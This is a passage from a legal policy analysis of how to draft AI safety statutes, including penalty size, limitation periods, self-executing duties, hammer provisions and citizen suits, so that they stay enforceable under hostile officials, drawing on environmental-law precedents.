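| | $1 million a day | $1 million per violation |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $90 million | $1 million |
| 2% chance now | $1.8 million | $20,000 |
| 15% chance in three years, discounted | $10.1 million | $113,000 |
| Total if the later enforcer can still sue | $11.9 million | $133,000 |
| Total with a two-year limitation period | $1.8 million | $20,000 |

In this example, the later enforcer accounts for about 85% of the expected penalty, and a two-year limitation period removes that entire share. The cap reduces the expected penalty even more, dividing every figure by 90. Under the cap, a company that would save more than $1 million by breaking the rule has no financial reason to comply, even if it is certain to be caught.

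SB 53 looks more like the second column. *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, its penalty section, allows up to $1 million "per violation", depending on severity, and does not make each day a separate violation. An attorney general could argue that each day or each missing document counts separately, but the company would dispute that, and the wording is unclear. For a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is less than a day's revenue.

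### How long a successor has to sue

Unless Congress has provided otherwise, the federal government has five years from the date a claim first accrues to sue for a civil penalty (*Time for commencing proceedings*, 28 U.S.C. § 2462).

The Supreme Court has read the five-year limit strictly. In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), it held that the clock starts when a fraud happens, even if the government discovers it later. In *Kokesh v. SEC* (2017), it applied the same limit to disgorgement, an order to hand over the profits of a violation. Both decisions were unanimous, as Rauh and Rauh note in Business Law Today. A drafter shouldn't count on judges to give a late enforcer more time.

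A five-year deadline to sue outlasts one hostile presidential term but not two. If a company breaks a federal rule a month after a hostile president takes office, a successor who arrives four years later has about 13 months left to sue. If the hostile president serves eight years, the successor can no longer sue over any violation from the first three.

California probably allows much less time to sue. SB 53's penalty section sets no deadline, so the state's general rules should apply, and *Code of Civil Procedure section 340* gives one year for a suit "upon a statute for a forfeiture or penalty to the people of this state". The three-year rule in *Cal. Code of Civil Procedure § 338* (2016) covers liabilities created by statute but excludes penalties. Section 338 does give three years for suits under certain named laws, such as the state's water quality act, which suggests that the legislature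 extends the period explicitly when it wants to. The one-year rule's application to SB 53 is still an inference, and an attorney general could argue that a continuing breach restarts the period or that the year begins only when the breach is discovered.

If the inference is right, the expected penalty falls sharply. A false statement that a developer made in January 2026, when the law took effect, could be safe from penalties in January 2027, possibly before the state has published its first summary of incident reports. If an attorney general served a four-year term and brought no cases, a successor could pursue only the last year's violations, and the later enforcer in the example above would add nothing to the expected penalty.

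### Evidence that enforcement changes conduct

The formula assumes that companies respond to the chance of a fine, and decent evidence from water pollution supports this. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 large pulp and paper mills in 23 regulatory jurisdictions between 1988 and 1996. The mills had to report their discharges every month, so the data included violations that regulators did not act on. There were 423 violations and only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000.

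Shimshack and Ward estimated how the chance of a violation in a given month changed after a regulator fined any mill in the state, controlling for factors such as mill size, season and inspection frequency. One additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about 64% over the following year. The fined mill improved only slightly more than its neighbors, a difference that was not statistically significant. The other mills seem to have learned from the fine that the regulator was serious. In the second year the effect shrank to about 27%, and the underlying estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero.

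They also looked at 44 formal actions that carried no fine, such as notices of noncompliance and administrative orders, and detected no effect on compliance.

It is unlikely that much of the result comes from regulators issuing fines after unusually bad spells, when violations would have fallen anyway. Unexplained runs of violations faded within about three months, while the average fine came more than five months after the violation. The small number of fines and the reliance on the mills' own reports are bigger concerns, although Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported differently when an inspector was present.

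If a new fine has a large effect that fades, violations may not rise immediately when a hostile enforcer takes over an office that companies believe will enforce the rules. Companies would take a year or two to learn that the threat had gone.

The second piece of evidence comes from an enforcement suspension that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced on 26 March 2020, early in the pandemic. The agency said it did not expect to seek penalties for missed routine monitoring and reporting where it agreed that COVID-19 was the cause. Persico and Johnson (2021), in *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, compared counties with many sites on the Toxics Release Inventory, the EPA's register of facilities that release toxic chemicals, with counties that had few. Pollution rose 11.8% in the first group relative to the second.

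Their working paper, *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic* (2020), compares daily fine-particle pollution in two groups of counties, divided at six sites, from 24 February to 25 April. It controls for stay-at-home orders and for how far people traveled, using mobile phone data. It assumes that pollution in the two groups would otherwise have followed the same path.

That is a lot to assume about the spring of 2020, when factories, traffic and power demand were all changing at once, probably not in the same way everywhere. The health results also changed between versions. Brookings' *Don’t ignore the links between poor air quality and public health* reported increases of 39% in daily cases and 19% in daily deaths from an earlier version, while the published figures were 53% and 10.6%. Andrew Wheeler, then head of the EPA, rejected the study, according to Canary Media's *Wheeler dismisses study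 claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases*. A smaller study of California counties, *Association of temporary Environmental Protection Agency regulation suspension with industrial economic viability*, found suggestive evidence for oil facilities but not enough for manufacturing.

The pollution estimate is still relevant to AI rules because the EPA had relaxed only monitoring and paperwork, leaving limits on factory emissions in force. If Persico and Johnson are right, some facilities polluted more once they thought nobody would be measuring. That is a reason not to assume that a safety law's reporting duties can be relaxed without harm.

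### The EPA in 2025 and 2026

The EPA's recent record shows that it can be hard to tell from official totals whether p has fallen. According to its *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026), the agency concluded 2,127 civil cases between October 2024 and September 2025, its highest total for a fiscal year in nine years, and assessed $652 million in civil penalties. But only 49 of those cases went through the courts, the fewest in the ten years of figures the agency published. There were 104 in 2016 and 60 in 2024, so the decline began well before the change of government. One case, against the truck maker Hino Motors, produced 69% of the penalty money.

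Cases often take years to conclude, so new lawsuits are a better guide to what a company should expect. The Environmental Integrity Project's *Environmental Enforcement Plummets in the First Year of Trump's Second Term* counted 16 federal suits against polluters in the year after the inauguration. Reilly (2026), in *Watchdog*, reports comparable figures of 67 for 2021, President Biden's first year, and 86 for 2017, the first year of Trump's earlier term. Sellers, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Making America Polluted Again*, found eight in the EPA's database through the end of November. All three sources are by critics of the administration or report on critics' work, but both counts are far below those for earlier years.

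Jeffrey Hall, the EPA's head of enforcement, defended the agency's record in Bloomberg Law's *EPA Touts Environmental Enforcement It Says Surpasses Biden* (2026). He said the agency was concentrating on clear violations and on getting companies back into compliance quickly, rather than caring mainly about penalties. Cynthia Giles, who held the same job under President Obama, responded that large polluters already know how to comply and need a motive to do so. She attributed 99% of the fiscal year's judicial penalties to the Biden administration, based on her own analysis.

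The pulp and paper evidence supports Giles. The EPA's compliance orders, which tell a company to fix a problem, rose from 707 to 971 in a year, but they resemble the actions that had no detectable effect on the mills. Administrative penalty orders also rose, from 1,084 to 1,107, but Sellers and colleagues found that the share of newly filed administrative cases with no federal penalty rose from 18% to 29% and the average penalty fell by nearly 30%. Hall said the new policy was working, though Bloomberg Law noted in March 2026 that it was still too soon to measure results. In September 2026, *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows* (Aldhous, 2026) still described an agency in retreat.

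These figures also suggest that a 2% chance of enforcement isn't an absurd input. The Environmental Integrity Project found more than 3,000 facilities that the EPA had listed as seriously violating the Clean Water Act for at least three years. Only 2% of them had faced any enforcement action in the previous year, and an action doesn't necessarily include a fine.

### How far this applies to AI developers

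Some differences between paper mills and AI developers lower the estimate, and others raise it. The mills reported monthly numbers that either exceeded a limit or didn't. Whether a developer followed its own safety framework is often a matter of judgment, and the evidence is usually inside the company, so the chance of detection is probably lower. But there are only a few large developers, and all of them would study the first penalty closely, so it could deter the others at least as strongly as a penalty against one mill deterred other mills.

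Penalties were also clearly not the mills' only reason to comply. Dividing the total fines by the number of violations gives about $2,700 per violation, a trivial sum for a large factory. Yet about 98% of mills complied in a typical month. Shimshack and Ward mention bad publicity and worse relations with the regulator as further costs of a violation, and some mills may simply have found it cheap to comply. A fuller version of the condition would be

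p × F + R > C

where R is the expected loss from damage to the company's reputation.

For a frontier developer, R could easily exceed any fine in the three state laws. Its business customers may ask about safety before signing a contract, and its researchers can find other jobs. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", and some developers would probably take a good deal of care without any law.

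Reputation deters violations only if people find out about them, though, and customers may never learn that a developer skipped a test its framework required. An enforcer who doesn't investigate therefore removes both the fine and much of the publicity that would have come with it.

Rivals can also raise the cost of complying. A company that delays a release to finish its tests loses more if a competitor skips the same tests and goes first. In a 1970 message that Sellers and colleagues quote, President Nixon likewise complained that the country had "given an economic advantage to the careless polluter over his more conscientious rival".

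Drafters should therefore estimate the value of each duty separately. Posting an existing document takes almost no effort and the public can check it, so most companies will probably keep doing it under a hostile enforcer. The size of the penalty and the time limit matter most for duties to delay a valuable model or to report an embarrassing incident that nobody outside the company knows about.

### Drafting choices that raise the expected penalty

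Daily penalties have the largest effect in the worked example. The bill can count each day a violation continues as a separate violation, as the Great American AI Act draft does. It should also define when a violation ends. For example, the violation could end when the company files a missed incident report or corrects a false statement.

The objection is that the penalty could be disproportionate. A developer that posts a summary 90 days late because of a clerical mistake would face the same $90 million maximum as one that hid a failed test. Large maximum penalties also give officials a way to threaten a company that has displeased the government. Requiring a court to match the penalty to the severity of the violation, as SB 53 does, reduces both problems. A lower daily rate for late paperwork would also help.

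The bill should set **a long limitation period**, since the default may be as short as California's one year. Ten years would outlast two four-year terms, and in 2024 Congress extended the period for violations of economic sanctions from five years to ten. The bill should also say whether the clock starts at the violation or when the state discovers it, because AI developers can hide a breach more easily than a factory can hide a discharge. A long period would burden companies, which would have to keep test records for a decade and defend decisions made by people who had left. A shorter period that starts on discovery, with an outer limit of ten years, might be a fair compromise.

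**Pausing the time limit for suing while enforcement is suspended** would let a successor sue over old violations. In the example, if enforcement stopped for three years and the two-year clock stopped with it, the company would again face the extra $10.1 million. A court order or a published policy has a date from which to start the pause, but it is hard to prove when an attorney general quietly stopped opening investigations. A long fixed time limit also covers quiet neglect, so it is the better main protection, with a pause for court orders as a supplement. Neither would have helped in Colorado, where the order bars enforcement over violations from the protected period no matter how much time is left to sue.

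**Limits on official waivers** are needed because a valid release of claims, like the one the Justice Department tried to give Apple and Google over TikTok, reduces every later pₜ to zero. A bill could bar officials from releasing a penalty claim except in a settlement that a court approves after public notice. It could also provide that an informal promise not to enforce is no defense in a later suit.

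Companies will reasonably object that they need to be able to rely on what the government tells them. Courts may refuse to punish a company that followed an official's assurance that its conduct was lawful. A bill can address this concern by letting the judge reduce the penalty for a company that honestly relied on such an assurance, without making the assurance a complete defense. It can also allow temporary relief for stated causes. The EPA's 2020 memo may have affected pollution, but it applied only where the agency agreed that the pandemic had caused the lapse, and it ended on 31 August of that year. If the bill is federal, a president might also argue that limits on settling the government's claims intrude on executive power. A state legislature that restricts its attorney general would avoid that argument, though a similar one may arise under the state constitution.

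## Write duties that bind without agency action

A penalty can't deter companies until they have a duty to violate, and many statutes leave it to an agency to create that duty by writing a rule. A hostile agency can then ensure that companies have nothing to comply with by never writing the rule. How easily it can do this depends on a few words in the statute.

### Four ways to word the same duty

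The table gives wording for a federal duty to report critical safety incidents, from the weakest form to the strongest.

| Form | Model wording | If the agency does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| May | "The Secretary may by rule require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents." | Companies never have to report |
| Shall | "The Secretary shall by rule require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents." | Companies need not report until a court finds the delay unreasonable and the agency obeys its order |
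| Shall by a date | "By 1 January 2028, the Secretary shall issue a final rule requiring frontier developers to report critical safety incidents." | Companies need not report until someone sues over the missed date and the agency obeys the court's order |
| Self-executing duty with a default | "From 1 January 2028, a frontier developer shall report each critical safety incident to the Secretary and the attorney general within 72 hours of discovering it. The Secretary may by rule shorten this period." | Companies must report within 72 hours from 1 January 2028 |

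SB 53's duty to report incidents already takes roughly the last form, since it began on a fixed date and needed no agency rule. But the law relies on the Office of Emergency Services to set up the channel for reports. If the office neglected this, a developer could say that it had nowhere to send them. A bill can close this gap by requiring developers to email the same information to the attorney general until the office publishes a form.

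### Suing an agency that is late

The Administrative Procedure Act requires federal courts to "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The Supreme Court read this clause narrowly in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). Conservationists had argued that the Bureau of Land Management was failing in its duty to preserve possible wilderness areas in Utah by letting people drive off-road vehicles there. The Court unanimously limited such suits to discrete actions that the law requires an agency to take (Sylvester 2024, *Compelling Compliance*). Justice Scalia's standard example of a failure that courts could remedy was an agency not issuing a rule by a statutory deadline.

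The word "may" gives a plaintiff almost nothing to enforce. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018) describes a case in which a federal appeals court rejected a claim that officials had failed to protect river herring and shad, because the statute said only that the Secretary of Commerce "may" prepare a plan. "Shall" can also fail if the verb after it is weak. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Interior Department began a review of its environmental procedures, then did nothing more for over six years. A court refused to order a decision because the law required the department to "continue to review" the procedures but didn't clearly require it to finish.

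An AI bill that told an agency to "ensure" that developers manage catastrophic risk would probably fail in the same way. A duty to "issue a final rule" or "publish a summary" is much safer, because a judge can tell whether the agency has done it.

When a statute sets no deadline for an agency to act, most courts judge delay by six factors known as TRAC, after a 1984 case about the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The length of the delay matters most, and judges tolerate less delay where health is at stake. In the original case, the court accepted a five-year delay after the FCC promised that it was moving quickly. The same court had earlier found three years too long for a rule on workplace exposure to ethylene oxide, a toxic gas. Courts often find a delay too long after two or three years, according to a survey that the Congressional Research Service cites. A hostile administration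 could use up most of a four-year term before a judge ruled against the delay, and the lawsuit would take more time.

A missed statutory date makes the case easier, but courts disagree about how much. The federal appeals court in Denver held in *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* that judges must order the agency to act, because "shall means shall". The appeals court in Washington, D.C., which hears many of the challenges to federal agencies, still weighs the TRAC factors. It once declined to issue such an order for a drug company, even though the FDA admitted that it had repeatedly broken a 180-day limit for reviewing generic drugs. Because the agency was late with everyone, the court thought an order would only move one company to the front of the line.

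Sylvester prefers the Denver approach, arguing that Congress already set the agency's priorities when it chose a date. A drafter need not wait for the courts to agree, because the bill could provide that a court finding a missed deadline "shall order the Secretary to act within 90 days". That should leave judges much less room for balancing.

The Clean Air Act lets anyone with constitutional standing sue the head of the EPA for failing to perform a nondiscretionary duty, after giving 60 days' notice. In 1990 Congress gave the agency twelve months to issue guidance on vehicle emissions inspections. The EPA missed the deadline, the Natural Resources Defense Council sued, and the agency published the guidance in November 1992, about a year late. A year's delay is tolerable for many rules, but several new generations of AI models could come out in that time.

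A court can order the agency to issue a rule but can't dictate what the rule contains. If the official in charge doesn't want a rule, a plaintiff seeking a strong one may win the case after three years and still get a useless rule.

These federal clauses don't apply to state agencies. In state court, the traditional writ of mandamus is more likely to succeed against a missed deadline than against a refusal to sue a company, because an official with a fixed deadline has no choice about when to act.

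### Deadlines help only a little

*Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) compared federal rules made with and without deadlines and found that deadlines sped agencies up by only a few months on average. The true effect could be somewhat larger, because Congress tends to attach deadlines to the more important rules, which may take longer anyway. Agencies working to a deadline were also more likely to issue interim final rules, which take effect before the public has commented, and they had to take staff and money from other work.

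Agencies often ignore statutory deadlines. The R Street Institute, a think tank, counted more than 1,400 missed between 1995 and 2014, over half of those Congress set in that period. Some of these deadlines were unrealistic. A federal rule usually takes one to two years, so the 180-day deadlines in the FRONTIER Act would be hard even for a willing agency. But unrealistic deadlines don't explain the worst delays. In 2010 Congress gave financial regulators nine months to write rules on bankers' incentive pay, and they still hadn't finished in March 2026.

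*A Race for the Regs*, a study of public laws from the same two decades, reasons that deadlines should work best when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, because allies want to settle their policies before losing power. If so, deadlines are least useful against hostile officials, where they are most needed.

### The 1984 hazardous waste law

Congress tried a stronger method after years of delay at the EPA. A 1976 statute gave the agency 18 months to write rules on hazardous waste. *An Overview of RCRA* (Hill, 1991) recounts that the EPA missed the deadline, faced a citizens' suit, and issued the rules in stages between 1980 and 1982 under a court order. President Reagan's first appointees then delayed further rules, and a scandal broke out over political favoritism in the waste programs.

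The 1984 amendments to the hazardous waste law made the rules stricter if the EPA failed to act. They banned companies from putting untreated hazardous waste in or on the ground, one group of wastes at a time. The EPA could set treatment standards, and companies could then bury waste that met them. If the agency set no standard, the ban would cover even waste that a company had already made safe. A strict default that takes effect if an agency is late is called a hammer provision. The dates below are calculated from the U.S. Code, which counts in months from 8 November 1984.

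| Date | Wastes | Default if the EPA had not acted |
|---|---|---|
| November 1986 | Solvents and dioxins | No land disposal |
| July 1987 | Liquids with high levels of cyanide, heavy metals or PCBs; strong acids; wastes high in halogenated organic compounds | No land disposal |
| August 1988 | First third of the other wastes on the EPA's list | Disposal only at sites meeting the standards for new ones, including double liners, and only if the company certified that it had no practical alternative |
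| June 1989 | Second third | Same as for the first third |
| May 1990 | All remaining wastes | No land disposal |

The EPA issued a rule for each group. Hill, who was an EPA lawyer, slightly overstates the agency's record in saying that every treatment standard came out on time, because the agency left some wastes in the two middle groups under the milder default until 1990. If anything, this exception supports the theory, since the EPA was slower where its delay did less harm to industry.

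For comparison, Congress set a six-month deadline with no default in the same statute for any waste that the EPA added to its list after 1984. The EPA missed that deadline, according to the agency's own *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*. The Environmental Defense Fund sued, the two sides agreed on a schedule in a consent decree, and the agency needed four sets of rules between 1991 and 1998 to catch up, partly because of a second lawsuit. The comparison isn't quite fair because six months was very short, but the EPA had also missed the 18-month deadline in the 1976 law, which had no default either.

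A hammer changes what companies want from the agency. Before 1984, a company with waste to bury gained from every month of delay. Afterward, it needed the EPA to finish its rules, because otherwise the company would soon have no legal place to put the waste. An official who opposed regulation in order to help industry would have had the same reason to act.

It is less clear how well this works against a determined opponent. The officials at the center of the scandal had left by 1984, so the EPA that met these dates wasn't obviously hostile to the program.

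The amendments also imposed some duties that left the EPA nothing to decide. Owners of existing waste ponds had four years to install double liners and a system for collecting leaks. Hill estimates that the requirement forced more than 90% of the ponds to close. A self-executing duty can therefore have large effects without any rulemaking, including closing sites that a more flexible rule might have saved.

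### Defaults for food labels and home loans

The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 required the FDA to propose new food-labelling rules within 12 months and issue final ones within 24. If the final rules were late, the proposals would become final by default. The FDA published its final rules in January 1993, about two months late, so the proposals had the legal status of final rules in the meantime.

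Magill (1995), in *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking*, found that the hammer pushed the FDA to settle the main questions and strengthened it against food companies and other parts of the executive branch. But the FDA itself "wanted to overhaul food labeling rules". According to a case study that the Congressional Research Service summarizes, the haste also led the agency to neglect other duties and pass decisions down to junior staff, and arguably left too little time for some scientific questions.

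This design would be a poor choice against a hostile agency, because the agency writes its own default. It could propose a rule with no content, miss the final deadline on purpose, and let the empty proposal become law. If it proposed nothing, no rule would become final. The 1984 approach is safer because the legislature wrote the default into the statute.

A third kind of hammer withholds part of an agency's budget until it issues the rule, as one federal statute has done, but an official who wanted a weaker agency would welcome the loss of funding.

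*Statutory Hammers* (Lipton, 2026) argues that Congress should use defaults far more often, including for AI. Its main example is the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. The act required mortgage lenders to check that borrowers could repay, and this would take effect automatically unless the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued its own rules within 18 months of opening. Lenders sent the bureau large amounts of data and won changes, such as adjusted fee limits for small loans. They didn't sue, and by 2024 their trade groups were defending the rules before the Supreme Court.

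The same act told the Federal Reserve to limit debit card fees to a "reasonable and proportional" amount but set no default. The Fed proposed a cap of 12 cents per transaction and settled on 21 cents plus a small percentage. After more than a decade of litigation, a judge in North Dakota struck the rule down in 2025, and an appeal was still pending when Lipton wrote. He blames the missing default, since without one banks could only gain if a court threw out the cap. But the lawsuits he describes came from merchants, who wanted a lower cap. A strict default would have given them more reason to sue, because winning would have brought the default back into force.

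This makes the example more useful for AI safety rules than Lipton suggests. If a hostile agency replaces a strict default with a weak rule, anyone who persuades a court to strike down the rule restores the default. Without a default, striking down the rule leaves nothing in force. A bill should state that the default revives, to avoid a dispute later.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, like the FDA, was a willing agency. None of these hammers has clearly been tested under officials who wanted the whole program to fail.

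Sylvester accepts that hammers may suit some situations, but she would rather have courts enforce ordinary deadlines. Legislators delegate technical questions because they lack expertise, she argues, so their defaults may be badly written, and an agency that missed its deadline would leave bad policy in place. Legislators may also be unable to agree on a default. Lipton answers that a default can be rough, such as a single number or a simplified scheme, because the agency can improve it later. His answer works better for some duties than for others. A legislature can easily choose 72 hours as the deadline for an incident report, but it would have much more trouble writing a test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

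A default can also be so harsh that companies don't believe it will take effect. If a bill banned every new frontier model until an agency issued testing standards, companies would expect the legislature to postpone the ban, and they would probably be right. The milder default in the 1984 law suggests a compromise. Until the agency acts, a large developer could release a new model only after an outside auditor had reviewed its risk assessment. The cost would make companies want a rule, but they could bear it for years if the agency never issued one.

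### Ways around a default

Two presidents could use the same clause very differently, so a drafter should check how a hostile agency might use its power to replace the default.

The simplest way for a hostile agency to weaken a reporting duty would be to issue **an empty rule**. It could meet its deadline with a rule that makes developers report only the incidents they themselves consider catastrophic. The best protection is to set the rule's minimum content in the statute, such as the events that a developer must report, the longest permissible deadline, and the facts that each report must contain. A court can then compare the rule with those requirements. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, which should make a plainly inadequate rule easier to challenge, but also helps companies challenge a strong rule that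 goes beyond the text.

**Exemptions** can do the same damage more slowly, as when the Treasury used an exemption clause to excuse domestic companies from reporting their owners. The 1984 law allowed only narrow exceptions. The EPA could postpone a ban for up to two years if the country lacked enough treatment plants. A single company could get one more year, renewable once, if it had signed a contract for treatment capacity that wasn't ready for reasons beyond the company's control. During any postponement, a landfill or pond that took the waste had to meet the newer standards. An AI bill could likewise give each exemption a stated ground and an end date, and require a safeguard while it lasts.

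**Delay in court** is harder to obtain against a self-executing duty because companies have no agency rule to attack for poor reasoning or an unaddressed public comment. They can still argue that the statute itself is unconstitutional, and the agreed freeze in Colorado shows how long that can delay a law. A severability clause would at least limit the loss by keeping the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part.

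A fixed date is also weak if the officials who must carry out the duty want to delay it. The REAL ID Act of 2005 prohibited federal agencies, starting in May 2008, from accepting driver's licenses that didn't meet new security standards. Officials kept postponing the date, and airport enforcement didn't begin until May 2025. Drafters should therefore place the duty on companies wherever possible. A hostile agency could still decline to punish a developer that broke the 72-hour rule, but it couldn't change the date the rule took effect.

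### When the technology outgrows the text

The more a statute settles in advance, the sooner parts of it will be wrong. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the AI law research institute LawAI, collects examples of rules that failed because they used a technical term as a stand-in for what legislators cared about. One example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which put royalties on digital recording equipment. Congress wrote it with digital tape recorders in mind, and its definition of a digital recording left out music stored on computer hard drives. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a court held that the act didn't cover the device and acknowledged that this would "effectively eviscerate" the law.

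People can also exploit a definition. A 1967 treaty prohibited placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", so the Soviet Union developed a missile that would come down before completing a full orbit.

A developer could evade the threshold of 10^26 computing operations by stopping training just short of it. And if better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.2 × 10^24 after four years (10^26 ÷ 3^4), little more than 1% of the amount that triggers the law. The threshold could also become too broad, since cheaper computing would bring in companies whose models were far from the frontier.

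LawAI recommends using fewer stand-in terms, reviewing and updating rules often, and stating a law's purpose in its text. A statement of purpose is easy to add, though it might not have saved the 1992 act, because the definition was clear and the court felt bound by it. Frequent updating is good advice for a government that wants the rule to work, but a hostile agency could use the same power to weaken the rule.

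One partial answer is a statutory minimum that agency rules may only tighten. The 1984 law set such minimums for the wastes due for a ban in July 1987. It listed a concentration for each chemical, such as 500 milligrams of arsenic per liter, and required the EPA to substitute stricter levels where necessary to protect health, but did not let it relax them. An AI bill could likewise let an agency lower the computing threshold but not raise it.

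This works well for anything a court can measure, such as days, dollars or operations, but badly for test methods, because it is hard to tell whether a new evaluation is stricter than the old one or merely different. Only the legislature can correct a threshold that has become too broad, and legislatures are slow. The $500 million revenue test reduces that problem by keeping the heaviest duties off small companies. An agency could also misuse its power to tighten the rules, for instance against a company that had annoyed the government, so the bill should require any change to apply to all developers alike.

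The default could also be a named outside standard that developers must follow until the agency issues its own testing rules. The legislature then doesn't have to write technical text. If the standard is guidance from a federal office such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a hostile administration could withdraw or rewrite it. A private body's standard is safer from that, though companies may have a strong voice in the body. The best-known international AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, mostly concerns how an organization manages AI and gives developers little guidance on testing for dangerous abilities. Legislators must also choose between a fixed edition, which goes out of date, and whatever edition is current, which lets an outside body change the law and may be unconstitutional in some states.

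The state laws' approach to testing probably suits a fast-moving field better, because each company chooses its own tests and can change its safety framework without any official's help. A company could weaken its tests, but a rule that the framework "may only be tightened" would discourage companies from promising much in the first place. A drafter can instead put a few firm requirements in the statute, such as testing before every release and keeping the results, and let companies change their methods.

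## Decide who outside government may sue

If only an attorney general may sue and the attorney general won't, a company can break a self-executing duty at little risk. The obvious answer is to let other people sue. In the Clean Air Act of 1970 and most of the major environmental laws that followed, Congress allowed citizen suits, in which private people or groups enforce a duty that a company owes to the public. None of the three state frontier AI laws allows citizen suits.

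### How a citizen suit works

Suppose a factory puts more ammonia into a river than its permit allows. Under the Clean Water Act, anyone whose interests the discharge harms can send a notice to the company, the state and the EPA. They must then wait 60 days, which gives the company time to fix the problem and the government time to take over the case. If neither happens, they can sue in federal court. The judge can order the factory to comply and can impose a penalty of up to about $68,000 a day for each violation. The penalty goes to the US Treasury, but a company that loses usually has to pay for the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts.

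The Clean Air Act works much the same way, but the judge can direct up to $100,000 of the penalty to projects that benefit public health or the environment. Both acts waive the 60-day wait for certain violations involving toxic pollutants. An AI bill could do the same for missed incident reports, since two months is a long time for a model's theft to go unreported.

A drafter who copies these clauses should make sure the verb tense covers past violations. The Clean Water Act lets people sue a company "alleged to be in violation". In *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), the Supreme Court held that this wording covers only violations that are continuing or likely to recur. The defendant, a Virginia meatpacker, had last exceeded its limits about a month before the suit. Congress later amended the Clean Air Act to cover past violations if they were repeated. Outsiders will often learn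 of a false statement about a model's risks or a late incident report only after the violation has ended, so an AI bill should cover anyone who "has violated or is violating" the act.

Few people used the Clean Water Act's citizen-suit clause in the 1970s. When federal enforcement declined under President Reagan in the early 1980s, groups such as the Natural Resources Defense Council began comparing factories' permits with the discharge reports that the factories had to file, and sued over the differences. Citizen suits can therefore make up for some of the enforcement that a hostile agency neglects. But those groups could prove their cases from public records. All three state AI laws keep incident reports confidential, so citizen suits would work much better for documents that developers must publish.

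### How a hostile enforcer can block the suit

Both acts bar a citizen suit if the government "has commenced and is diligently prosecuting" a court case over the same violation. The bar is sensible because a company shouldn't have to fight two cases over one breach, and a government that is pursuing the breach properly should control the litigation. But it also gives an official who wants to protect a company a reason to sue it, since the government's case can block a citizen suit.

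In April 1992 Friends of the Earth and other groups told Laidlaw, a waste company, that they would sue over mercury from its incinerator in South Carolina. Laidlaw's lawyer then asked the state's environmental agency to sue first. The agency agreed, and Laidlaw drafted the complaint against itself, filed it and paid the filing fee. On the last day of the 60 days the groups had to wait before suing, Laidlaw settled with the agency, agreeing to pay $100,000 and make "every effort" to comply with its permit.

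A federal judge found that this was not diligent prosecution and let the groups' suit go ahead. He later found that Laidlaw had saved about $1.1 million by breaking its permit and imposed a penalty of $405,800.

Other plaintiffs may fail, because federal appeals courts generally presume that the government is being diligent, as the one in Richmond did in *Piney Run Preservation Association v. County Commissioners* (2008). They don't treat a lenient settlement as proof of a lack of diligence. An attorney general who avoided Laidlaw's more embarrassing steps could sue on day 59, ask for a small penalty and settle a few months later. If a developer had saved $5 million by skipping tests and settled for $50,000, it would keep 99% of the gain and have a good argument that the settlement had ended everyone else's claims.

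A drafter can keep the bar but make it harder to abuse:

A government action blocks a citizen suit only while it is pending in court and only if it covers the same violation. It must also seek an order ending the violation and a penalty of at least the company's gain or the statutory maximum, whichever is lower. The defendant must prove that the government's case meets all these conditions. If that case pauses for more than 60 days, it no longer blocks citizen suits. A settlement ends citizens' claims only if the court hears anyone who gave notice and then finds that the settlement secures compliance and an adequate penalty.

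The sentence about pauses covers agreed freezes like the one in Colorado. Under the last sentence, a company will pay less to settle with an attorney general, because the settlement might not protect it from other plaintiffs. Letting an adequate settlement end all claims should keep that reduction small.

The clause also leaves out administrative penalties. Under the Clean Water Act, an agency that is diligently pursuing a penalty through an internal process can block citizens from seeking one in court, unless they gave notice first and sue within 120 days.

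### Who is injured by an unpublished safety framework?

Even a well-drafted clause can't let everyone sue in federal court, because the Constitution requires standing. *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) sets out the usual test. A plaintiff needs an injury that is concrete, personal, and actual or imminent. The defendant must have caused it, and a court must be able to remedy it.

The plaintiffs in *Lujan* said that American-funded projects abroad threatened endangered animals. Two of their members had visited the animals' habitats in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to return, but neither had definite plans, so the Court ruled that they faced no imminent injury. The Endangered Species Act allowed "any person" to sue, but the Court held that Congress can't turn the public's general interest in proper administration of the law into an individual right.

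*Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), which grew out of the incinerator case, was more favorable to plaintiffs. The trial judge had found no proof that the mercury harmed the river, but the Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the relevant injury was to the plaintiffs. People who lived nearby had stopped fishing and swimming there because of reasonable concerns about pollution. The Court also held that penalties paid to the Treasury could help the plaintiffs by deterring further violations.

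*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) was stricter. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could claim damages for the false alerts, because for everyone else the error had stayed in a file. *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a Progressive Policy Institute paper by Goldberg and Hansen, argues against private enforcement of AI laws. It quotes the Court's analogy of a woman who drives near a reckless driver but gets home safely, which would be "cause for celebration, not a lawsuit".

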